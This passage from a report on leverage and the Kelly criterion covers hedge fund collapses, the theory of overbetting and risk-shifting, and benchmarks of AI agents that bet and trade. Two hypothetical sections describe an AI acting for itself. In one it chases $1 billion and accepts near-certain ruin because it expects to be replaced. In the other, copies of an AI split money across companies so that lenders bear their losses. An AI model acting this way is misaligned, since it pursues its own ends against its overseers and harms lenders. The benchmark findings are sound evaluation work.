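The Financial Times reported in November that Aschenbrenner had talked to brokers and investors about relaunching Situational Awareness, including a return to leverage and possibly new outside money in 2027. Neither plan was final, according to Hedgeweek's summary of the report, *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. JPMorgan had withdrawn its lending, and the fund had grown to about 30 employees. The 88.5% gain covers the year only to the end of September, so it excludes the fund's results in the October sell-off of AI shares.

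Regulators are also examining the July trading. The SEC subpoenaed several large banks, according to *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026). Such an inquiry doesn't imply wrongdoing, and the fund has promised to cooperate.

### Long-Term Capital Management and Archegos

Two earlier collapses followed different routes to the same kind of forced sale.

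| Fund | Leverage before the collapse | Loss | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Capital Management, 1998 | About 27 | Over $4 billion, about 90% of its capital | The partners and investors, while 14 banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion to prevent a default |
| Archegos, 2021 | About 4.4 | All of its roughly $36 billion of capital | The owner and employees, plus banks that lost over $10 billion |
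| Situational Awareness, 2026 | Up to about 4, by most accounts | 67% in July, or about $20 billion | The fund's investors, while the lenders got their money back |

Long-Term Capital Management made many small bets that the prices of similar securities would converge. For example, it would buy a government bond and sell short a nearly identical one that cost slightly more. Each bet had little risk, and the partners, who included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics, expected gains on some to offset losses on others. The fund earned over 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to investors without shrinking its positions to match, which raised its leverage.

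In August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its debt. Frightened investors around the world bought the safest and most easily traded securities, which widened all the price gaps that the fund had bet would shrink. The fund lost 44% of its capital that month. Bets that had seemed independent lost money for the same reason, and at leverage of 27, a fall of less than 4% in the net value of the fund's assets was enough to wipe it out. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the fund's lenders together to arrange a rescue without public money, and the lenders later recovered what they had put in.

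Even the fund's first investors lost heavily. According to Roger Lowenstein's history *When Genius Failed*, a dollar invested in 1994 had grown to $2.85 after fees by April 1998 but was worth 23 cents by the time of the rescue. The first investors in Situational Awareness came out far ahead because that fund had gained much more before its collapse and lost a smaller share of those gains.

Archegos, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, made a few very large bets through total return swaps, contracts in which a bank buys shares and passes the gains and losses to its client for a fee. This kept the bets hidden, because the banks appeared as the owners of the shares and each bank saw only its own contracts with Archegos. In about a year, the firm's capital grew from $1.5 billion to $36 billion and its positions reached about $160 billion, partly because its own buying pushed up the prices of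 the shares it held.

When one of those companies, ViacomCBS, sold new shares in March 2021, its share price fell and the banks issued margin calls that Archegos could not meet. The banks that sold quickly lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. Semafor's *High flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* calls the Situational Awareness sale a sequel to Archegos and notes that the earlier collapse led some banks to tighten their limits.

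Secrecy helped Archegos borrow too much. Situational Awareness was hurt by publicity, because investors studied its filings for ideas. Both funds held too many shares to sell without moving prices, so a quick sale would raise less than the value lenders assigned to those shares.

### Funds that borrowed and survived

These three cases cannot show how often leveraged funds fail, because people remember them for the size of their losses. Many funds borrow for decades without a crisis, and many small ones close without attracting attention. An estimate of the failure rate would need to include every fund that borrowed, along with its leverage at the time.

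Looking only at successful funds is just as misleading, since reckless borrowing can produce an excellent record for a while. Suppose 1,000 managers all use twice the Kelly leverage, prices move without jumps and the risk-free rate is zero. Their long-run growth rate is zero, but about 200 of them will multiply their starting money by 16 before they lose half of it. A gain like the one Situational Awareness had made by June 2026 is therefore not enough to show that a manager's leverage is sensible.

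The returns of the Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, are harder to attribute to luck. Gregory Zuckerman's history *The Man Who Solved the Market* reports that from 1988 to 2018 it earned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after them. Its leverage was often around 12 and sometimes as high as 20, several times that of Situational Awareness. But Medallion spread its money across thousands of short-term positions, both long and short. Robert Mercer, one of its leaders, said it was right only 50.75% of the time, so Medallion, like Thorp's partnership, depended on making a very large number of trades.

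Medallion's yearly returns before fees had a standard deviation of about 32%, and with a risk-free rate of 3%, its Sharpe ratio was about 2. An investor at full Kelly has a volatility equal to the Sharpe ratio, or about 200% in this case, so Medallion was using about a sixth of its Kelly leverage. This estimate is rough because yearly figures leave out brief losses and the formula assumes smooth prices. It still shows why a fund can be cautious at a leverage of 12 when another is reckless at 4.

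Medallion came under pressure too in August 2007, when many funds that traded on similar statistical patterns sold at the same time, and it lost about a fifth of its value within days. Its founder, Jim Simons, ordered his staff to cut positions, although some wanted to trust the models and keep trading. The fund still had enough capital to benefit when prices recovered, and it finished the year up more than 70% after fees.

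## When a borrower might reasonably exceed the Kelly limit

The Kelly limit applies to a borrower who wants the fastest long-run growth and bears every loss. Some borrowers have other aims, such as raising a fixed sum by a fixed date, and some can leave part of their losses to a lender. These borrowers may do better, by their own standards, with leverage above the Kelly limit.

### Samuelson's objection

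Economists often describe a person's attitude to risk with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth. The person chooses the bet with the highest average utility. Kelly's rule maximises the average logarithm of wealth, so it suits someone for whom every doubling of wealth is equally valuable. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that people with other utility functions have no reason to follow the rule, however long they invest.

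*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) describes three imaginary investors from Samuelson's letters. In each round, a stock is equally likely to quadruple or to fall to a quarter of its price, and cash earns nothing. The last column below assumes ten rises and ten falls.

| Investor | Utility of wealth w | Share of wealth in the stock | Typical growth per round | $100 after 20 typical rounds |
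|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harriet | −1/w | 22% | 18% | $2,671 |
| Dick (Kelly) | log w | 50% | 25% | $8,674 |
| Tom | √w | 100% | 0% | $100 |

Tom bets twice the Kelly amount, and his typical wealth doesn't grow. But he cares about the average square root of his wealth, and by that measure a round of his own strategy is worth as much to him as a certain gain of 56%, while a round of Dick's Kelly strategy is worth only 41%. The difference compounds, so Kelly's rule gets worse for Tom the longer he plays. For a 20-round game, he would want about eight times as much starting money before he agreed to bet like Dick.

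Kelly's defenders accept this mathematics but reply that Dick will almost certainly end up richer. After 20 rounds he has a 94% chance of being ahead of Tom, and this approaches 100% as the game continues. Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprint of a 1979 article, conceded that a Kelly investor would beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars", where N is the number of rounds. He still preferred to follow his own taste for risk.

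Ziemba quotes a compromise from Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory. If an investor's utility depends on final wealth, Kelly's rule may never become even approximately right. If it depends on the growth rate achieved, Kelly's rule is best in the long run. Samuelson therefore established that theorems about growth can't determine what an investor should want, while Kelly's defenders established that an investor who pursues another goal almost certainly gives up long-run growth.

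*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* derives the logarithm from the way wealth compounds over time, without any assumption about taste. It warns that a free choice of utility function can justify reckless behaviour. Tom's behaviour may well be reckless, but he hasn't miscalculated.

Neither side claims that Kelly betting is safe. Ziemba reports a simulation of 1,000 runs, each made up of 700 bets with an average profit of 14 cents per dollar staked. Full Kelly multiplied the starting money more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, while half Kelly did so in only one. But the worst full Kelly run turned $1,000 into $18.

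For most people, Samuelson's argument is a reason to borrow less than Kelly recommends. He thought that the preferences of Harriet, his more cautious investor, matched the evidence from financial markets fairly well. Only someone who dislikes risk less than Dick, whose preferences lead him to borrow exactly what Kelly recommends, has a reason to exceed the limit.

Ziemba calls Tom's strategy overbetting. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) explains its appeal. The paper proves that over a long period, an investor with a utility function like Tom's or Harriet's bets like a Kelly investor who has the wrong odds. Tom bets as if the stock rose in 80% of rounds, and Harriet as if it rose in a third of them. Most of Tom's average utility comes from runs in which the stock does rise about 80% of the time. The chance of at least 16 rises in 20 rounds is only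 0.6%, so Tom's strategy will almost certainly disappoint him.

A strong fear of ruin can bring such an investor back towards Kelly. Eden and colleagues consider someone with utility w − 1/w, who values large fortunes in proportion to their size but for whom losing everything is infinitely bad. In their example, a stock has a 95% chance of gaining 10% each round and otherwise loses 80%, while cash loses 3%. Someone who cared only about average wealth would put everything into the stock. Under their rule for long periods, the investor who fears ruin puts in about 87%, slightly more than the Kelly share of 82%.

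### Fixed sums and deadlines

Some borrowers need a particular amount, and anything less is useless to them. Chen, Shepp and colleagues (2005), in *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos*, imagine a Mr G who has $20,000 and owes a loan shark $100,000. The loan shark will kill him at dawn unless he repays in full, and he can only get the rest by gambling at a casino.

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage showed that if the casino's odds are fair or worse, Mr G cannot do better than to bet boldly. On each bet he stakes everything he has, or just enough to reach $100,000 if that is less. He bets $20,000, then $40,000 if he wins. If he wins both, he has $80,000 and stakes only the $20,000 he still needs.

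The table compares bold play with a series of $1,000 bets, at even money.

| Chance of winning each bet | Chance of reaching $100,000 with bold play | Chance with $1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 47.4% (American roulette) | 17% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 52% | 22% | 80% |

At roulette, the casino keeps on average about 5 cents of every dollar staked, so a gambler who makes many small bets loses far more than one who makes a few large ones. When the gambler has the edge, small bets give the average gain time to accumulate. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* shows that raising a fixed stake helps in an unfair game, hurts in a favourable one and makes no difference in a fair one.

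Bold play is not always best when the debt accrues interest, although a target that rises with every bet would seem to favour it even more. Chen and colleagues prove that it remains best for even-money bets at fair or unfavourable odds. But earlier work by two of them with another colleague found exceptions for long shots, such as an unfavourable bet that pays 3 to 1 when the debt grows by more than a third with each bet.

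A deadline can make bold play attractive even to a gambler with an edge. With a 52% chance of winning each bet, a gambler who stakes $1,000 at a time needs about 1,500 bets on average to reach the target or go broke. If Mr G has time for only four bets, the Kelly stake of 4% of wealth can raise his money by at most 17%, so he has no chance of reaching the target. Bold play gives him a 21% chance.

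Browne (2016), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, first published in 1999, finds the investment strategy with the best chance of reaching a given sum by a given date. If prices move smoothly, interest is zero and borrowing is unlimited, the best chance of multiplying wealth by r within T years is

**Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/r) + S√T)**

Here S is the Sharpe ratio, and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Without an edge, S is zero and the formula reduces to 1/r. The table shows the chance of multiplying wealth by ten with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

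| Deadline | Full Kelly | Best strategy for the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 80,000 | 22% |
| 10 years | 38% | 62% |
| 50 years | 95% | 99% |

Kelly is nearly as good as the best strategy over 50 years, in line with Breiman's theorems, but almost useless over one year. The best strategy has the same result as buying a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if the price ends above a certain level and nothing otherwise. An investor who follows it over one year therefore has a 78% chance of ending up with nothing. Reproducing the option with borrowed money might also require enormous leverage just before the deadline, which margin rules would prevent.

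Such a gamble makes sense only for someone who considers narrowly missing the target as bad as losing everything. *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) extends Browne's approach to investors who also care how far short they fall.

An AI could have a goal that requires a fixed sum, or it could value every extra dollar equally. Suppose it has $1 million, needs $1 billion for a plan, has no use for a smaller sum and expects its developer to replace it within a year. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, its best chance of reaching $1 billion is about 0.5%, and it would accept a 99.5% chance of ruin for that chance. An AI that valued every extra dollar equally would also ignore the Kelly limit, because more leverage always raises average wealth when the expected return exceeds the cost of borrowing. Eden and colleagues note that the philosopher Jeffrey Russell regards people who chase tiny chances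 of enormous rewards as fanatics.

A single AI of this kind would probably go bankrupt quickly. An AI with a use for smaller sums, such as paying for the computers it runs on, would have reason to be more careful.

### When lenders bear part of the loss

So far the borrower has paid for every loss. Limited liability passes some losses to the lender, which can make even a bet that loses money on average attractive to the borrower. Economists call taking such bets risk-shifting. Suppose a company has $100 of assets and $90 of debt, so its equity is $10. It considers a bet that is equally likely to gain $20 or lose $50. The bet loses $15 on average, but the owners end up with either $30 or nothing, an average of $15. On average, the owners gain $5 and the lender loses $20.

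Kuszmaul (2026), in *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined*, works out how far a borrower could take this. A company starts with $1 and tries to reach r dollars. Every bet must be fair, with an average profit of zero, but the company can lose up to L times its equity on each one. It stops betting when it reaches r dollars or has no equity left.

If L = 1, the company can lose only its own money. Fair bets leave its average wealth at $1, and it ends with either r dollars or nothing, so its chance of success is exactly 1/r whatever its strategy, or 1% for r = 100.

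With L = 10, the company's chance of reaching $100 depends on its strategy. A single bet that would take it straight there succeeds 9% of the time. Trying to double the money on each bet raises the chance to about 53%. Smaller steps are better still, because each win gives the company more equity to borrow against. If each bet has a 99.9% chance of adding 1% to the company's equity and otherwise loses ten times its equity, the company needs about 463 wins in a row to multiply its money by 100, and has a 63% chance of getting them.

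As the steps shrink, the chance of success approaches

**r^(−1/L)**

| Leverage | Chance of 10 times the money | Chance of 100 times | Chance of 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 63% | 40% | 25% |
| 10 | 79% | 63% | 50% |
| 20 | 89% | 79% | 71% |

To prove that no strategy can do better, Kuszmaul tracks the company's equity raised to the power 1/L, counting negative equity as zero. On average, this quantity grows most with bets that risk the full L times equity to gain a fraction ε. Such a bet wins with probability 1/(1 + ε/L), and a win multiplies the quantity by (1 + ε)^(1/L), which is at most 1 + ε/L. The average therefore cannot rise above its starting value of 1. The quantity ends at r^(1/L) if the company succeeds and at zero if it fails, so the chance of success is at most 1/r^(1/L).

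Because the bets create no wealth, the average gain to the company's owners equals the average loss to its lenders. At r = 100 and L = 10, the owners end up with about $63 on average for each dollar they put in, so the lenders lose about $62 on average.

Kuszmaul illustrates the model with Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose failure in 2008 deepened the financial crisis. By his figures, its equity grew about eightfold between 1995 and 2008, from $3.4 billion to $26 billion, with leverage between 20 and 40. A company making fair bets without leverage would have at most a one-in-eight chance of growing that much. With leverage of 20, the chance under the model is about 90%. Lehman was worth roughly minus $150 billion when it went bankrupt.

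The comparison shows that Lehman's growth was weak evidence of skill, but it does not prove that the bank's bets were merely fair. Kuszmaul notes that some of the added equity may have come from selling new shares, and that an investor in the S&P 500 would have made about 1.8 times their money over the period. The model also assumes that a bet can wipe out everything the company owns. Lehman's fall from $26 billion to minus $150 billion was a loss of about seven times its equity, not twenty. With L = 7, the chance of eightfold growth is about 74%, which is still high.

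### How lenders protect themselves

The advantage depends on lenders who absorb losses. If a lender always sells the collateral before equity turns negative, the company can never lose more than its own money. Its chance of multiplying that money by r through fair bets then falls back to at most 1/r, however much it borrows. At r = 100 and L = 10, selling in time cuts the chance from 63% to 1%.

A lender that sells slightly too late gives away much less than the model implies. In the earlier example of a crypto trader with $1,000 of equity and a $10,000 position, a sudden 12% drop cost $1,200. If that were the worst possible loss, L in Kuszmaul's formula would be 1.2, and the chance of multiplying the money by 100 would be about 2%. Many borrowers also don't have limited liability, since customers of American brokers owe any shortfall left after a forced sale.

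A lender can also charge for the risk. When the company makes the 1% bets at L = 10, it fails about once in 1,000 bets, and the lender then loses the whole loan. Interest of 0.1% per bet covers that loss. Because the loan is nine times the company's equity, the interest equals 0.9% of equity, and a win adds 0.1% instead of 1%. The chance of multiplying the money by 100 falls back to 1%.

Kuszmaul argues that interest does not change the broad conclusion as long as it is below 1/L per bet, because the company can switch to bigger bets. At L = 10, it might try to triple its money each time, which fails one time in six. With interest of 10% per bet, it would still have about a 32% chance of multiplying its money by 100. But the lender would need to charge 20% to break even on such bets, and at that rate the company's chance is again 1%. The borrower's advantage therefore comes from the lender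 underestimating the risk.

Lenders can easily make that mistake, because a company that makes the 1% bets looks excellent until it fails. A bank might conclude from 463 profits without a loss that the company has an edge, but a company with no edge would produce the same record 63% of the time. Lenders therefore need to know what the borrower owns as well as how much it has earned, but none of Archegos's banks could see the positions it held with the others.

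Guarantees can discourage or encourage risk-taking. If a company's owner promises to repay its debts, the owner's other assets are at stake too, which reduces the incentive to gamble. Government deposit insurance leaves savers with less at stake and little reason to ask how a bank invests, so regulators have to limit the bank's risks instead.

The risk of losing access to credit also discourages reckless bets. In the risk-shifting example, the bet gives the owners an average gain of $5 but has a 50% chance of ending the business. If future borrowing would be worth more than $10 to them on top of their current equity, they should refuse the bet. This deterrent is weak for a borrower who is already close to failing, who plans to borrow only once, or who can borrow again under another name.

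### Many separate borrowers

Someone who wanted to exploit limited liability could split their money among several companies, so that one company's creditors could not claim another's profits. Suppose two companies each have $10 of equity, and each makes a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose $50. The table shows the owner's average final wealth.

| | Bets are independent | Bets always win or lose together |
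|---|---|---|
| Two separate companies | $60 | $60 |
| One combined company | $40 | $60 |

If the bets are independent, keeping the companies separate helps the owner when one wins and the other loses. The owner keeps the winner's $60 and abandons the loser, whose lender loses $40. In a combined company, the gain would have to cover the loss, and the owner would have only the original $20. If the bets always win or lose together, one company's gain would never have to cover the other's loss, so separation doesn't help.

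Correlation also makes it much more likely that every company fails. Suppose someone sets up ten companies at L = 10, where Kuszmaul's model gives each a 63% chance of multiplying its money by 100. If their bets are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 21,000. If they all make the same bets, it is 37%. In an intermediate case, a shared mistake has a 10% chance of ruining all ten at once, while each company's overall chance of failure is still 37%. The chance that all ten fail is then just over 10%, and adding more companies could not reduce it below 10%.

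Copies of one AI model would be prone to such shared mistakes in their forecasts, because they would have the same training and might read the same news. Giving each copy a separate account would not make their bets independent. Different models with different strategies would spread the risk better, if they made different errors.

Related companies that borrow separately gain at the lenders' expense only if the lenders bear losses. If every lender sells in time to avoid a loss, the companies' chance of multiplying their total money by r through fair bets is still at most 1/r. Lenders can also treat related companies as one borrower or ask each to guarantee the others' debts, but only if they can tell that the companies are related.

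## How AI agents have sized bets and used leverage

An AI that borrows to grow its wealth needs an edge, a stake that fits the edge and the ability to carry out its plan. Several groups have tested language models for these by giving them real or simulated money to bet or trade with. Most of the agents lost money, mainly because they had no edge. Mistakes in execution added to the losses, and bad sizing turned some of them into ruin. People ran the Situational Awareness fund, so its collapse isn't a test of this kind, even though the fund reportedly spent about $49,000 a day on Claude.

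### Agents without an edge

*KellyBench*, a test that the company General Reasoning published in April 2026, is the closest match to Kelly's repeated bets. Each agent bets throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season, which had matches on 120 days. It starts with a bankroll, which the published results scale to £100,000, and its task is to maximize the bankroll's long-run growth rate. It receives match records since 1993, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, and it can write its own forecasting software. It cannot borrow, because no stake may exceed the money it has left.

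Each of five models played the season five times and lost money on average. Three of the 25 runs made a profit and six lost everything.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | Extra forecasting error per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 0.054 |
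| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 0.080 |

The last column compares the agents' forecasts with the bookmakers' using log loss, which penalises a forecast more the less probability it gave the actual result. Every model's forecasts were worse than the bookmakers', and the models with the worst forecasts lost the most.

The bookmakers' margin made it even harder to profit. The probabilities implied by the odds added up to about 105.3%, so an agent that agreed with the bookmakers would lose about 5 pence of every pound it staked. Suppose the bookmakers think a team has an even chance of winning. Fair odds would return £2.00 for each pound, but the bookmakers' odds return £1.90. At those odds, the Kelly stake is zero unless the team's true chance is above 52.7%. If the true chance is 55%, the Kelly stake is 5% of the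 bankroll, half what it would be at fair odds.

The right stake for an agent with no edge was zero. In one run, GPT-5.4 came close to this after finding that its forecasts were slightly worse than the odds. It bet a penny at a time on 60% of matchdays. It could not avoid betting entirely because the rules required at least one bet per matchday.

People did a little better. One person with two years of football forecasting experience spent a week on the problem, designed about 260 predictors and kept fewer than ten. The resulting strategy made only 39 bets all season and earned 5.1%, though by its own probabilities it had a 38% chance of losing money. An AI researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 0.7% on average over three extra runs with access to a good-practice checklist written by betting experts. There may therefore have been a small edge, but one season is too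 short to prove it.

All the models had trained on data from after the season ended, which may have included some results. In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled in its reasoning that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, but it followed its forecasting software anyway, as the rules required. General Reasoning saw no sign of cheating, and agents secretly using the results should have made money.

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the startup Nof1, let AI models trade real money with leverage. In the first season, which ended on 3 November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. The models had the same instructions and price data, saw no news and made a decision every two or three minutes, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. The maximum leverage was 20x, according to Sina's Chinese-language article *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha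 Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

In a crypto trading contest among six AI models, Qwen3 Max gained $2,232 and DeepSeek gained $489, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost $3,081, Grok 4 lost $4,531, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost $5,671 and GPT-5 lost $6,267. Together the six lost 28% of their money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives the same 63% loss for GPT-5. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the same two winners but gives different final balances for the other four models, including a loss of $4,201 for Claude.

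A second round, which Nof1 calls season 1.5, ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025, according to the student paper *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*. Eight models, including the newer GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, traded American technology stocks in four separate contests, one of which called for high leverage. Each model started each contest with $10,000. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of their combined starting money. That figure doesn't show how much of the loss came from leverage.

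Results were more even in currency trading. *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong's business school, describes a test in which ten models each started with $100,000 and traded on live prices for six weeks. Returns ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen3.5 Plus to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek V3.2, while GPT-5.4 roughly broke even.

Luck alone could produce that spread. If ten traders had no edge and 25% yearly volatility, the best would typically gain about 13% in six weeks and the worst would lose about 13%. A Sharpe ratio estimated from six weeks of returns has a standard error of about 2.9, and one estimated from the 17 days of Alpha Arena's first season has a standard error of about 4.6. Neither test was long enough to reliably distinguish the Medallion fund, which has a Sharpe ratio of about 2, from a fund with no edge.

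Results from many contests are more informative than the ranking in any one of them. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 market contests for AI models, according to ThinkAdvisor. In every contest, at least one model made money, as you would expect from luck, but the median model was profitable in only two of the 11.

The largest record comes from DX Research Group (DXRG), which runs platforms where users set up AI agents to trade. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) analyses two of these platforms. On the first, 3,505 accounts traded memecoins, cryptocurrencies based on jokes and internet trends, with real money and without leverage. The median account lost about half its money in three weeks, partly because each trade cost 2.3% in fees.

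The second platform opened in June 2026 and offers leveraged perpetual futures, mostly in simulated $10,000 accounts that follow live prices on the exchange Hyperliquid. By 26 July its agents had lost a combined $217,000, and without fees they would still have lost $148,000. Over four days in August, 41% of their trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary Hyperliquid traders with small and medium-sized accounts. The simulation makes the agents' results look better than they would be in real trading, because simulated trades always go through at the current price and the agents never make the regular payments that perpetual futures require.

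### Large stakes on doubtful forecasts

The Kelly formula gives a sound stake only if the probability put into it is accurate. On the first day of one *KellyBench* run, Claude Opus 4.6's forecasting software gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40% chance of beating the champions, Manchester City. The bookmakers offered odds of 8, which imply a 12.5% chance. At those odds, a 40% chance of winning gives a full Kelly stake of about 32% of the bankroll. The agent used quarter Kelly and staked 8%. Including two smaller bets on the same match, it lost 13% of its money that day.

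Full Kelly staking would have caused heavy losses for even the best forecasters. At fair odds, if a full Kelly bettor's forecasts are worse than the bookmaker's, its log wealth falls on each bet, on average, by the difference between their log losses. Claude Opus 4.6's log loss was 0.016 higher than the bookmaker's, and it placed an average of 202 bets, so its log wealth would have fallen by about 3.2. That is a loss of about 96% of the bankroll, even without the bookmakers' margin. This estimate is rough because the agents often had several bets open at once. Claude actually lost an average of 11%, because it used between 15% and 25% of the Kelly stake and many of its bets were smaller still.

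Nine of the 25 runs used no principled rule for setting stakes. One Gemini 3.1 Pro run staked 38% of its bankroll across 13 bets on the second matchday and never recovered. Another loosened its own rule until it accepted bets with an expected loss of up to 10%, and it also went bankrupt. About 55% of the runs that scored lowest on the experts' checklist went bankrupt, compared with about 8% of those that scored highest. Runs earned checklist points for fractional Kelly staking, so the score partly measures caution.

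Leverage makes the same dependence on forecasts more dangerous. Nof1 published the full record of a trade that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made in Alpha Arena on 19 October 2025. Claude had an account worth $10,259 and bought $67,000 of Bitcoin futures with the exchange's leverage setting at 20. The new position alone was 6.5 times the account's equity, and Claude already held a $12,400 position in another cryptocurrency. Claude planned to sell after a rise of 2.8% or a fall of 1.5%, and reported a confidence of 0.72.

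The table treats the trade as a bet on which of those two prices Bitcoin would reach first, and ignores fees.

| Chance of reaching the higher price first | Kelly leverage |
|---|---|
| 36% (no edge) | 0 |
| 39% | 3 |
| 42% | 6.5 |
| 72% | 37 |

If Claude's confidence was an accurate probability, its leverage was less than a fifth of the Kelly level. If the true chance was 39%, the same position was about twice the Kelly level, where growth falls to zero. Bitcoin reached the higher price within 16 hours and Claude made about $1,800, but one success is weak evidence of the true chance. Nof1 found that the models' stated confidence seemed unrelated to how well they traded, and Claude finished the season with a large loss.

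### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

The Kelly formula divides by the variance, so a trader should use much less leverage when prices swing more. The DXRG agents did not adjust for this. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the price had moved over the previous 24 hours.

| Volatility group | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Positions liquidated | Median return on the position |
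|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest. With the same edge in both groups, Kelly leverage would be about 32 times lower in the most volatile group. If the edge rose in proportion to volatility, Kelly leverage would still be 5.7 times lower. Instead, median leverage stayed at 5 and positions tended to get larger.

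The platform liquidated 205 of the 6,400 positions (3.2%), which accounted for 74% of gross losses. Barton and colleagues note that the simulation liquidated positions about twice as late as Hyperliquid would have, so real trading would probably have been harsher.

A leverage of 5 posed limited risk to most of these accounts because it applied to each position separately. An agent that opened a $5,000 position had to set aside only $1,000 as collateral, so liquidation of that position would cost a $10,000 account about a tenth of its money. Median leverage across the whole account was only about 0.1 in August. The data therefore provides little evidence about agents that borrow several times their entire wealth, though it does show that agents ignored volatility when they sized trades.

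### User settings or the model's own judgment

Barton and colleagues argue that the platform around a model determines its leverage more than the model's reasoning does. Users give each agent written instructions and adjust five settings, including risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each one-point increase in the risk setting added about 0.43 to leverage. When users named a leverage in their instructions, the agents followed it closely. Consistent differences between agents explained 60% of the variation in leverage, while market conditions and recent profits explained very little.

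Liquidations also depended heavily on the agents' settings. Trend-following agents with the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 62% of the liquidations. Trend-following agents with a lower setting held 411 positions and had no liquidations.

To make the agents more careful, the platform required them to work out how far the price could move before liquidation. They stated this distance for 45% of new positions but chose the same leverage as before. The platform liquidated 5.8% of the positions with a stated distance, compared with 1.2% of the others. Stating the distance probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents were more likely to state it when already planning an aggressive trade.

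The claim about settings is uncertain, partly because users chose their own settings, and those who wanted risky agents may also have written riskier instructions. Moving from the lowest to the highest risk setting changes leverage by only about 1.7, so the setting explains only part of the difference between agents. DXRG runs the platform and analysed its own data, and it has an interest in showing that platform design matters. But it has reported its agents' losses openly and withdrawn three of its earlier findings.

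The DXRG data also cannot show how much the choice of model matters, because 86 of the 91 agents active on one day in July used Qwen3.7 Plus. Alpha Arena gave different models identical instructions, and Qwen3 Max consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of those taken by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Hong Kong test, where all models had the same leverage settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 used relatively high leverage and had larger drawdowns, while GPT-5.4 kept its positions small. Both the model and the settings therefore matter, but each test could detect only the effect of the one it varied.

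Shared instructions can push every model towards risk. In early trials of Alpha Arena, the agents traded so often that fees consumed their small gains. Nof1, the organiser, responded by introducing leverage, encouraging fewer and larger positions, and tying the size of each position to the model's confidence. The high leverage in the contest was therefore partly Nof1's choice, and is weak evidence of how a model would trade if it were free to choose.

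### Raising the stake after a loss

After a loss, a Kelly gambler bets the same share of a smaller bankroll, so the stake falls. Some language models raise their stakes instead. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), six models played a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time. The machine kept an average of 10 cents of every dollar bet, so the Kelly stake was zero and the best decision was to stop at once.

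Each of the six models started every game with $100 and could stop at any time. Bets were fixed at $10 in half the games, and the model chose bets of $5 to $100 in the other half. Bankruptcy rates across the models ranged from 0% to 3.1% with fixed bets and from 5% to 72% with variable bets. After a loss, the share of the balance that models bet rose by an average of 58% with variable bets. It rose by 10% with fixed bets, only because the balance had shrunk.

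Larger bets explain only part of the difference. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave three of the models the same maximum bet in both versions. Every bet in the fixed version was the maximum, while in the variable version the models could bet any amount up to it. Bankruptcy rates were still 7 to 45 percentage points higher in the variable version. In a similar comparison, GPT-4o-mini could bet up to $70 but bet only $15 to $20 on average. It kept playing for 17 to 20 rounds, though, and lost for the same reason as the roulette player who makes many small bets.

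A further test with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave it more freedom one step at a time.

| Rule for the stake | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
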